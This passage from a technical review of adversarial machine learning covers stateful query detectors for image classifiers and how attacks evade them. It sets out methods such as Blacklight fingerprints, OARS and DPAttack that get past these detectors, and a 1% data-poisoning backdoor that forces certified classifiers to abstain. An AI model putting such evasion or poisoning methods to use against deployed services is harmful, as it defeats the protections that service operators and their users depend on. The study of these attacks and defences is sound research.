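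The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 0.05. The NES attack estimates the gradient from the labels of randomly changed copies. In the rows marked "disguised", the attacker alters each image before submitting it, so that it looks different to the detector but should still get the same label. The last attack trains a substitute model on the answers and is the only untargeted one.

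| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| NES, disguised by brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| NES, disguised by a trained network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Boundary Attack, disguised by a trained network | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| Substitute model | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

Chen, Carlini and Wagner conclude that an attacker would need about 200 accounts to make one adversarial example with the Boundary Attack, but the measured average is higher, at 288. The detector needs 50 stored queries for comparison, and 14,720 queries divided by 288 detections is about 51 queries per detection, so the detector caught the attack almost every time as early as it could.

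The estimate of 200 accounts therefore depends mainly on how many queries the attack makes. HopSkipJump needed an average of 1,205 queries on CIFAR-10 in later tests of another detector, with a different distortion limit. At one detection every 51 queries, the attack would use about 24 accounts. An attack that needed fewer than 51 queries would never trigger the detector.

The trained disguise increased the interval to 138 queries per detection. The detector caught this attack 97 times with the encoder, but only 12 times when it compared raw pixels.

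Chen, Carlini and Wagner also considered an attacker who has only one account and somehow knows when the next query would trigger an alarm. If the service remembers queries for 100 hours, waiting out 97 alarms would take more than a year. If it remembers the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could send random images to push out the old ones, but the attack would cost about $1,500 rather than $20. These figures are a poor guide to attacks by someone who can open accounts cheaply.

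Stateful detection can't catch an adversarial example that the attacker made entirely on a substitute model, because there is no search to observe. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest combining stateful detection with training on adversarial examples from several other models. In their test, this cut the success rate of transferred single-step attacks from 73.8% to 14.4%, but the ordinary error rate rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

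### Blacklight's fingerprints

Li, Shan and colleagues, in *Blacklight*, argue that a detector should ignore accounts. In their example, an attacker switched accounts after every ban and completed the attack in 328 queries. The per-account detector caught six of those queries and answered the other 322. An attacker could also find out how many queries an account can make before a ban, and always stop before reaching that number.

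Putting all customers' queries into one history would solve this, but comparing encodings is slow. With a million stored CIFAR-10 queries, Chen, Carlini and Wagner's method took 12 seconds per new query, while the classification itself took 50 milliseconds. Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds because it compares short fingerprints, which it computes in four steps:

1. It adds a secret random number to each pixel value and rounds the result coarsely, in steps of 50 out of 255. Most tiny changes to the image disappear.
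2. It writes the pixels out in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. It turns each window into a number with a one-way hash, a function that always gives the same output for the same input but that no one can practically run backwards.
4. It sorts the hashes and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.

Two nearly identical images share most of their windows, and so most of their top 50 hashes. Blacklight refuses a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint. It doesn't ban the account, so a false alarm denies an honest user one answer.

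Li, Shan and colleagues ran eight attacks with up to 100,000 queries each, on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 500 from ImageNet. The attacks were targeted, and the attackers kept submitting queries after refusals. The table shows the label-only attacks that earlier sections describe, with an l2 limit equivalent to about 13 steps out of 255 per pixel value.

| Data | Attack | Success without Blacklight | Share of queries detected | Queries before first detection | Success with Blacklight |
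|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 95% | 64.4% | 25 | 0% |
| | HopSkipJump | 100% | 97.1% | 7 | 0% |
| | QEBA | 99% | 96.9% | 6 | 0% |
| | SurFree | 100% | 96.8% | 8 | 0% |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 74% | 95.1% | 42 | 0% |
| | HopSkipJump | 99% | 98.7% | 7 | 0% |
| | QEBA | 100% | 98.3% | 6 | 0% |
| | SurFree | 100% | 97.6% | 7 | 0% |

The Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10 got answers to more than a third of its queries but never succeeded, even with a million queries.

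Blacklight flagged 0.37% of a million ImageNet training images. It also flagged an average of 0.37% of photographs from Flickr, with 80,000 for each of 20 search words and rates from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". It flagged 1.74% of about 554,000 frames from YouTube videos of celebrities. For the Flickr and YouTube tests, Li, Shan and colleagues first removed pixel-for-pixel duplicates, which Blacklight would always flag. A service could handle those separately, since repeating an earlier answer gives an attacker no new information if the model always gives the same answer for the same image.

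They also tried to evade their own detector. No attack that rotated, shifted or added noise to its queries both succeeded and avoided detection. But a larger distortion limit helped the attacker. With a limit of about 38 steps out of 255, Blacklight detected only 55% of HopSkipJump attacks on CIFAR-10. Requiring 15 matching hashes instead of 25 raised this to 80%, but increased the false-alarm rate on that dataset from practically zero to 0.74%.

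The strongest attack by Li, Shan and colleagues first probed the detector to infer its settings, then altered each query accordingly. It succeeded on up to 25% of images when the detector did not use its secret random numbers, and on none when it did. Even an attacker who knew the settings failed, because the changes needed to escape detection were so large that the model's answers no longer revealed where the boundary was. They conclude that an attacker cannot both hide the search and make progress with it.

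### Attacks that learn from refusals

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* that an attacker can often avoid detection and still complete the search. A refusal or ban reveals that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Their method, OARS, uses early refusals to learn how different the queries have to be, then adjusts the rest of the search to stay just beyond that point. Earlier methods disguised the images without this feedback, so their changes tended to be either too weak to avoid detection or so strong that they ruined the search.

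Feng and colleagues added OARS to six attacks, including HopSkipJump, QEBA, SurFree and the Boundary Attack, and tested them against four detectors: the detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner; Blacklight; PIHA, which uses a different kind of image fingerprint; and a detector for malware classifiers. The detectors stayed active throughout, including while OARS was learning from them. Ordinary attacks had a success rate close to 0% against the best detector, while the best OARS version reached almost 100% against each of the four. OARS also had a high success rate against several modified detectors.

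This result undermines the claim that an attacker can't search while avoiding detection, at least for those four detectors. It doesn't show that every similarity detector must fail, because a stricter detector forces the attacker to space the queries farther apart, and at some distance the search should stop working. But a stricter detector also flags more honest customers, so the dispute is partly about how many false alarms a service can accept.

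An attacker can also evade a similarity detector by using a search whose queries the detector doesn't classify as similar. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected 0% of the attacks by DPAttack, their 2026 method. DPAttack also leaves any detector fewer queries to examine, since it often succeeds within 50.

### Adding the order of the queries

Lee and colleagues responded to the evasions in June 2026 with a two-phase detector. They point out that detectors like Blacklight use a fast approximation of similarity, because measuring it directly would take too long. An attacker can therefore look for images that are similar but don't count as similar under the approximation. Lee and colleagues showed this by getting a modified Boundary Attack past Blacklight.

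The first phase of their detector resembles Blacklight but rounds pixel values more coarsely and partly at random, and accepts weaker matches. This catches more attacks but also more harmless sequences, such as stills from a security camera. The first phase groups similar queries and passes a group to the next phase once it contains at least 15 queries.

The second phase tracks how the model's probabilities change over time. It takes the class the model gave the first image in the group and records the probability of that class for each later image. In an attack, these probabilities tend to drift because the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. Lee and colleagues expect no such trend in honest sequences, even when the images are alike. The service can run this check without showing customers the probabilities.

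To tell drift from chance, the detector uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for patterns in a series of measurements. It computes

Q = n(n + 2) × the sum of r_k² / (n − k) over the chosen lags k,

where n is the number of queries and r_k is the correlation between probabilities that are k queries apart. A large Q is unlikely to arise by chance. Take a group of 15 queries and look only at neighbouring ones (k = 1). A correlation of 0.6 gives a Q of 6.6, which chance would produce about 1% of the time, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 4.6, or about 3%. Lee and colleagues set the cut-off at 2.5%, so the detector would flag the first group and not the second.

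They tested the detector on simulated traffic. For each dataset, they shuffled together 5,000 ordinary images and 1,000 stills from each of two camera feeds, then inserted the first 50 queries from attacks, keeping those queries in order. The table shows averages over five kinds of attack: the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, a variant of HopSkipJump designed to evade Blacklight, and the score-based Square Attack and SimBA. "Retuned" means that Lee and colleagues adjusted Blacklight's settings for the highest accuracy on this traffic.

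| Data | Detector | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| | Blacklight, retuned | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| | Two-phase detector | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | Blacklight | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| | Blacklight, retuned | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| | Two-phase detector | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Lee and colleagues summarize this as a true positive rate of up to 1.00 and a false positive rate of at most 0.06. The 0.06 is an average, and the false positive rate was 0.09 against the Boundary Attack on ImageNet.

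The false positive rate in this test is the share of flagged queries that did not belong to an attack. Blacklight's 0.37% on ImageNet is the share of honest queries that were flagged, so the two rates can't be compared. The share of flagged queries that are honest also depends on how common attacks are. If a detector flags 940 attack queries and 60 honest ones, the rate is 0.06. With a tenth as many attack queries and the same number of honest ones, it would flag 94 and 60, and the rate would be 0.39. Attacks on a real service are probably much rarer than in this test, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

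A second test, which used separate sequences of 50 queries, avoids this problem. The two-phase detector flagged all 100 attack sequences on each dataset and none of the 300 harmless ones, which contained random images, noisy copies of one image, or successive camera stills. Blacklight also flagged every attack, but on CIFAR-10 it flagged 97 of the 100 noisy-copy sequences and all 100 camera sequences too. This is good evidence that the order of the queries helps separate attacks from harmless repetition.

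Both tests used only the first 50 queries of each attack, which may be the easiest to recognize. The probabilities change steadily during HopSkipJump's first binary search, but the attack chooses the random changes in its later queries independently of one another, so the pattern over time may be much weaker in those queries.

The detector's speed is another limitation. It identified attacks after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, and some DPAttack searches would have finished by then. Lee and colleagues did not test the detector against DPAttack.

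Lee and colleagues tested OARS only against the first phase, with 20 images per dataset. To avoid detection, OARS had to change its queries roughly twice as much as against Blacklight, and no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But the same OARS attacks also did poorly against Blacklight, succeeding on no CIFAR-10 images and on 35% and 55% of ImageNet images, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported almost 100%. The newer test therefore probably used a weaker version of OARS or harder conditions, which makes the failure of OARS weaker evidence for the two-phase detector than it seems. Lee and colleagues also did not test an attack designed to hide the time pattern.

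### When some queries cost more than others

All these methods treat one query as being as costly to the attacker as another until the detector reacts. That is unrealistic for a filter that blocks nudity or malware, as Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. An image that passes the filter costs its sender almost nothing, while one that the filter flags can lead to a suspended account. They write the cost of an attack as

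cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag).

An efficient search along the boundary gets about half of its queries flagged, because the most informative queries are equally likely to land on either side. Debenedetti and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, treating the original class as the forbidden one, and found that between 50% and 84% of queries were flagged, depending on the attack. HopSkipJump needed 1,752 queries to reach a median l2 distortion of 10, and 953 of them were flagged.

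Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned several attacks to approach the boundary from the permitted side. A binary search among 1,000 positions takes about ten queries, and around five get flagged. Moving forward one position at a time can take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one gets flagged. HopSkipJump's gradient estimates can't reduce flagged queries by making more queries in this way, because each random change has an even chance of landing on the wrong side. They replaced these estimates with an older method that measures the distance to the boundary in many directions.

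The next table gives the results on ImageNet, relative to the original version of each attack.

| Attack | Goal | Reduction in flagged queries | Change in permitted queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | l2 distortion of 10 | 1.6 times fewer | 1,419 times more |
| Opt | l2 distortion of 10 | 7.3 times fewer | 352 times more |
| RayS | l-infinity distortion of 8/255 | 2.4 times fewer | 3.4 times more |
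| RayS, compromise version | l-infinity distortion of 8/255 | 1.8 times fewer | 8% fewer |

For RayS, the redesign is clearly worthwhile. For HopSkipJump, it avoids about 340 flagged queries but adds more than 1.1 million permitted ones. By the cost formula, this helps the attacker only if a flagged query counts at least 3,300 times as much as a permitted one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the redesign may or may not help the attacker. A limit on all queries does little on its own, but it is useful here because 1.1 million queries would take one account more than 15 months at Twitter's limit of 2,400 posts a day.

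Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS on a commercial nudity detector, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another filter had classified as indecent. The original attack reached a median distortion of 32/255 with 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The redesigned attack made 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. The detector's owner didn't ban anyone, but under a rule like Facebook's, which restricts an account after seven violations, the redesigned attack would have needed about 12 accounts instead of 25.

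An ordinary image classifier has no forbidden class, so none of its answers would normally make a customer look suspicious. If the classifier could refuse to label an image by answering "unknown", the service could treat frequent refusals as suspicious. An attacker searching along the edge of the "unknown" region would be refused on about half of the queries, but honest users with poor photographs would also get refusals.

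Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that the redesigned attacks also do not account for similarity detectors. Approaching the boundary in tiny steps produces long runs of nearly identical images, which Blacklight is designed to detect. Penalizing flagged queries and checking for similar ones would probably hinder the attacker more than either measure alone, but neither Debenedetti and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested the combination.

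## What refusing to answer costs honest users

An unknown class affects everyone who uses a classifier, even when nobody is attacking it. It replaces some wrong answers, which helps users, but it also replaces some right ones. The harm to users depends on how many right answers they lose and on what happens after a refusal. Some attackers may also want to cause refusals, and a confidence threshold makes that easier.

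### Coverage and risk

Suppose honest users submit 1,000 images to a well-calibrated classifier that would label 930 of them correctly. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of different confidence thresholds.

| Threshold | Images refused | Refused but would have been right | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 70 | 7.0% |
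| 0.70 | 80 | 46 | 92% | 36 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 143 | 80% | 13 | 1.6% |
| 0.99 | 400 | 333 | 60% | 3 | 0.5% |

Each row is one point on a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the answers against coverage. If a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, the model can keep the error rate low without giving up much coverage. The area under the curve is the average error rate over all levels of coverage.

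As the confidence threshold rises, more right answers are withheld for each error avoided. The threshold of 0.70 withholds 46 right answers to avoid 34 errors, but going from 0.90 to 0.99 withholds another 190 to avoid only 10. In a calibrated model, withholding answers given with confidence 0.9 loses nine right answers for every error avoided, and withholding those given with confidence 0.99 loses 99. This is why Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.9 when an error is considered ten times as bad as a rejection.

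In the barrier-zone tests, a threshold of 0.99 reduced a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 93% to 79%. Out of every 1,000 images, the network refused 140 that it would have labelled correctly. It would have mislabelled only about 70, so at least two thirds of its refusals withheld correct answers. Random answers reduced the accuracy of Aithal and Li's ImageNet networks much less, but the threshold there was 0.3, and few images from honest users fall below that.

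### The trade-off theorem

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that a designer can't avoid this kind of drawback by choosing the refused region more cleverly. They consider two classes and a classifier with a fixed decision boundary. Inputs from class 0 have a known probability distribution f₀ and make up a share p₀ of all inputs, while f₁ and p₁ describe class 1. An attack changes the distributions to f̃₀ and f̃₁, and the proof assumes nothing about how it does so.

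As in Laidlaw and Feizi's work, a refusal counts as an error on unattacked inputs (nominal error) but not on attacked ones (adversarial error). Suppose the designer enlarges the refused region by adding an area A₀ on the class 0 side of the boundary and an area A₁ on the class 1 side. Then

increase in nominal error = p₀ × f₀(A₀) + p₁ × f₁(A₁)

decrease in adversarial error = p₀ × f̃₀(A₁) + p₁ × f̃₁(A₀),

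where f(A) is the probability that an input falls in A. The first line counts right answers that the classifier now withholds. The second counts attacked inputs that had crossed to the wrong side and now get a refusal. The published proof swaps the two areas in the second line, but the conclusion is the same. Both amounts are positive as long as inputs from both classes can fall in the added areas. The result therefore holds whether the designer uses a confidence threshold, a trained null class or any other rule.

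The theorem follows almost directly from counting refusals as errors in one measure and not in the other, and it compares a refused region only with a larger one that contains it. It therefore doesn't rule out one design being better than another on both measures when the two refuse different inputs, as CARL was by a small margin in Laidlaw and Feizi's tests. Al Makdah and colleagues also leave open whether moving the decision boundary and the refused region together could improve the trade-off.

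Their example shows why the position of the region matters. The input is a single positive number, and the two classes are equally common. Each class follows an exponential distribution, with a rate of 1.5 for class 0 and 0.5 for class 1, so class 0 tends to have smaller values. The attack changes the rates to 1.2 and 0.7, which makes the classes more alike. With the boundary at 1.10, the classifier misclassifies 31% of unattacked inputs and 40% of attacked inputs.

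If the defence refuses everything between 0.60 and 1.60, nominal error rises to 48% and adversarial error falls to 24%. Refusing everything between 1.10 and 2.90 gives the same nominal error, but adversarial error falls only to 28%. When the region is the best one for a given nominal error, moving either edge slightly outward reduces adversarial error by the same amount per unit of added nominal error.

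Counting every refusal of an attacked input as a success can also make a defence look better than it is. When *Robust Privacy* (2026) tests whether a classifier leaks private information, it requires the classifier to label every query, because otherwise an attacker "might fail simply because the model refuses to answer". Such failures would be most common on difficult tasks, where the classifier refuses more often.

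### Attackers who want a refusal

A threshold moves wrong answers farther from the original image, but it puts refusals closer than the wrong answers used to be. In the two-class logistic model from the moved-boundary argument, a threshold of 0.9 moved the nearest wrong label from 0.50 to 0.72 away. The original image has log-odds of −5, and the "unknown" band starts at −2.2. At 10 log-odds per unit of distance, the band is (5 − 2.2)/10 = 0.28 away, little more than half the distance to the nearest wrong label without the band. At a threshold of 0.99, the band is only 0.04 away.

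An attacker who counts "unknown" as success can use a label-only attack in the usual way to search for the nearer edge of the "unknown" zone. The attacker also needs a starting image that the model refuses, and heavy random noise may be enough to produce one. The tests of BUZz and barrier zones counted refusals as failed attacks, so they don't show how easily an attacker could force a refusal.

Whether a forced refusal does harm depends on the fallback, which is what the system does when the model doesn't answer. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) divides fallbacks into those that give a less reliable answer and those that delay or deny the service. A refusal is nearly harmless if a person has time to review the image. For example, a museum sorting its photographs could set the refused ones aside for a curator.

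In other systems, refusing to answer is itself harmful. A login system that can't recognise its owner's face locks the owner out. A self-driving car that can't interpret its surroundings may stop in traffic or suddenly need its driver to take over. A spam filter must either deliver a message it can't classify, which is what a spammer wants, or hold it, which may keep an important email from an honest user.

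Human review also has limited capacity. Lorenz and colleagues write the average cost of an input as

total cost = model cost + a × fallback cost,

where a is the share of inputs that the model refuses. They estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model. If cost is proportional to time, a refusal rate of 1% makes the average input 11 times as expensive as the model alone, and a rate of 50% makes it 501 times as expensive. An attacker who can trigger refusals at will could therefore overwhelm the reviewers. One of their examples is an app store that sends uncertain malware checks to staff, where a flood of refusals would delay honest developers' updates.

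### Forcing certified classifiers to abstain

Lorenz and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on classifiers that use a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no change within a set limit would alter the label. If the proof fails, the classifier abstains. Their attacker plants a backdoor during training, a hidden weakness that a particular mark in an image activates, rather than searching for a boundary. The attacker adds randomly labelled images with a small white square in one corner, equal in number to 1% of the training data. The network never learns a stable answer for images with the square, so the proof usually fails and the classifier abstains.

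The next table shows the share of images for which the certifier succeeded. The l-infinity limit was 0.02 for handwritten digits and 0.005 for German traffic signs. "Provable" training optimizes the network for certification.

| Data and training | Images with the square, no attack | Images with the square, after attack | Ordinary images, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 88.3% | 15.6% | 86.6% |
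| Digits, adversarial | 92.3% | 15.7% | 91.5% |
| Digits, provable | 97.2% | 33.8% | 97.2% |
| Signs, ordinary | 47.3% | 13.1% | 38.4% |
| Signs, adversarial | 63.1% | 17.5% | 56.4% |
| Signs, provable | 83.0% | 40.8% | 82.2% |

The attack changed almost nothing on ordinary digits, so a developer who tested the network on them would be unlikely to notice it. The backdoor was easier to spot on traffic signs, where certification of ordinary images fell by 6 to 8 points unless the network had provable training.

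Poisoned data alone reduced certification by at most 77 percentage points in the main tests and 85 in a separate one. In the paper's abstract, a drop of up to 95 points is attributed to poisoning 1% of the data, but that drop comes from a stronger attack in which the attacker trained the whole network. The poisoning failed against provable training on digits at a limit of 0.05, where the certifier still succeeded on 93.6% of images with the square. But networks trained this way labelled few of those images correctly, so the certifier mostly proved that wrong labels were stable.

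These attacks require access to the training data or the network, which a label-only attacker doesn't have, and the classifiers abstain when they lack a proof rather than when they lack confidence. The advice from Lorenz and colleagues about fallbacks still applies to an unknown class. They argue that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, not only the occasional hard case, and that designers should try to guarantee a limit on how often anyone can force refusals.

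### Miscalibration and unusual inputs

The same threshold can make one network refuse few inputs and another refuse most of them. Al Makdah and colleagues trained four handwritten-digit classifiers with different caps on how fast their outputs could change as the image changed. At a threshold of 0.95, the classifier with the loosest cap refused about 10% of the input space. For the classifier with the tightest cap, the refused share grew almost evenly from zero at a threshold of 0.5 to 100% at 1, so it was roughly 90% at 0.95. That classifier was also the most robust of the four without refusals. Making a network smoother can therefore make it refuse far more inputs at the same threshold.

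If a network is underconfident, a confidence threshold withholds more right answers than its value suggests. Suppose 97% of the answers that a network gives with confidence 0.85 are right. A threshold of 0.9 would withhold about 32 of these right answers for every error it avoided. An overconfident network refuses too little, so wrong answers get through. A designer can instead set the threshold so that the network refuses a chosen share of a set of clean images, say 5%, but that rate holds only for users whose images resemble the set.

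Images from honest users can differ from the training data because of rain, a cheap camera or a bad connection. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested CIFAR-10 networks on images with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and simulated weather. A network with standard adversarial training correctly labelled 85.1% of clean images and 76.1% of damaged ones. Its error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of images it answers), rose from 3.4% to 7.1%.

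Even if the network had been less certain of every wrong answer than of any right one, it would have had to refuse at least 10% of the clean images and 20% of the damaged ones to keep its error rate at 5%. Harder tasks require more refusals. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same method labelled 60.6% of clean images correctly, so the minimum is 36%.

### Who gets refused

Refusal rates can differ widely between users with the same overall coverage. In the first example, the model refused 200 of 1,000 images at a threshold of 0.90. Those could be 150 of the 900 images from most users (17%) and 50 of the 100 from a smaller group (50%). The same people may also be refused repeatedly, because their face or camera is the same each time.

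A group can also lose right answers without getting much protection from wrong ones. If the model is often confidently wrong about the group's images, raising the confidence threshold withholds many right answers and leaves the wrong ones in place.

Some evidence suggests that refusals fall unevenly across kinds of image. Blacklight's false-alarm rate on Flickr photographs was more than thirty times as high for "snail" as for "fly". A system must also refuse more damaged images to keep the same error rate, so it would refuse users with poor cameras more often. Neither result compares groups of people. Researchers ran most tests of unknown classes on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and traffic signs, which contain no information about users. A service that recognises faces or voices would have to measure coverage separately for each group.

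### Selective classification under attack in 2026

Selective classification means answering only when the model is sufficiently certain. Sournac and colleagues compared six existing forms of adversarial training with their own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT). An EV-AT network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. It adds one to each amount and divides by the new total to get probabilities, so evidence of 8 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox" becomes 9/12, 2/12 and 1/12. Training penalizes the network when an attack changes these amounts, which discourages both wrong labels and unjustified certainty.

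AUROC measures how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. The table gives results for one CIFAR-10 network architecture. Both attacks, PGD with 100 steps and AutoAttack (a standard combination of several attacks), had an l-infinity limit of 8/255. TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT are newer forms of adversarial training.

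| Training | AUROC, clean | AUROC, damaged | AUROC, PGD | AUROC, AutoAttack | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 86.8% | 85.1% | 77.7% | 97.5% | 85.1% | 51.6% |
| TRADES-AWP | 81.0% | 79.1% | 78.2% | 93.9% | 84.9% | 55.9% |
| IKL-AT | 81.4% | 79.4% | 77.7% | 93.2% | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| EV-AT | 85.7% | 84.1% | 79.1% | 97.0% | 88.2% | 55.4% |

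Making a network more robust doesn't necessarily make its refusals more accurate. Networks trained with TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT resisted AutoAttack more often than those trained with standard adversarial training, but their uncertainty predicted errors on clean images less accurately. Honest users therefore lose more answers at the same error rate.

Separation was better under AutoAttack than on clean images, probably because of how AutoAttack works. Its standard program returns the original image when it fails to fool the network, so the score compares unchanged images that the network got right with changed images that it got wrong. PGD changes every image, and separation under PGD was worse than on clean images for all four methods. Neither attack was designed to get past a refusal rule, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

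Under attack, a classifier may have to refuse most images even when its uncertainty still largely separates correct from incorrect predictions. In a test by Sournac and colleagues with different training images, three of the existing methods had to refuse 74% to 82% of images under AutoAttack to keep their error rate at 5%. Perfect separation would have required refusing only 42% to 47%. The methods' AUROC was between 91% and 93%, but because about half of their predictions were wrong, even a small overlap in uncertainty let through too many errors. Sournac and colleagues write that under attack, uncertainty "no longer separates correct from incorrect predictions", but their AUROC figures contradict this.

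EV-AT did better in this test, and it had the best combination of accuracy and uncertainty, averaged over clean and AutoAttack images. Part of its advantage came from how it scores uncertainty. In one set of PGD tests where every method used the same uncertainty score, wrong answers made up 13.1% of all inputs for EV-AT and 13.4% for TRADES-AWP, averaged over all levels of coverage.

A service can't tell in advance which images come from attackers, so honest users would face the same strict threshold. Sournac and colleagues don't report how many clean images the networks would refuse at the thresholds that kept errors under attack to 5%.
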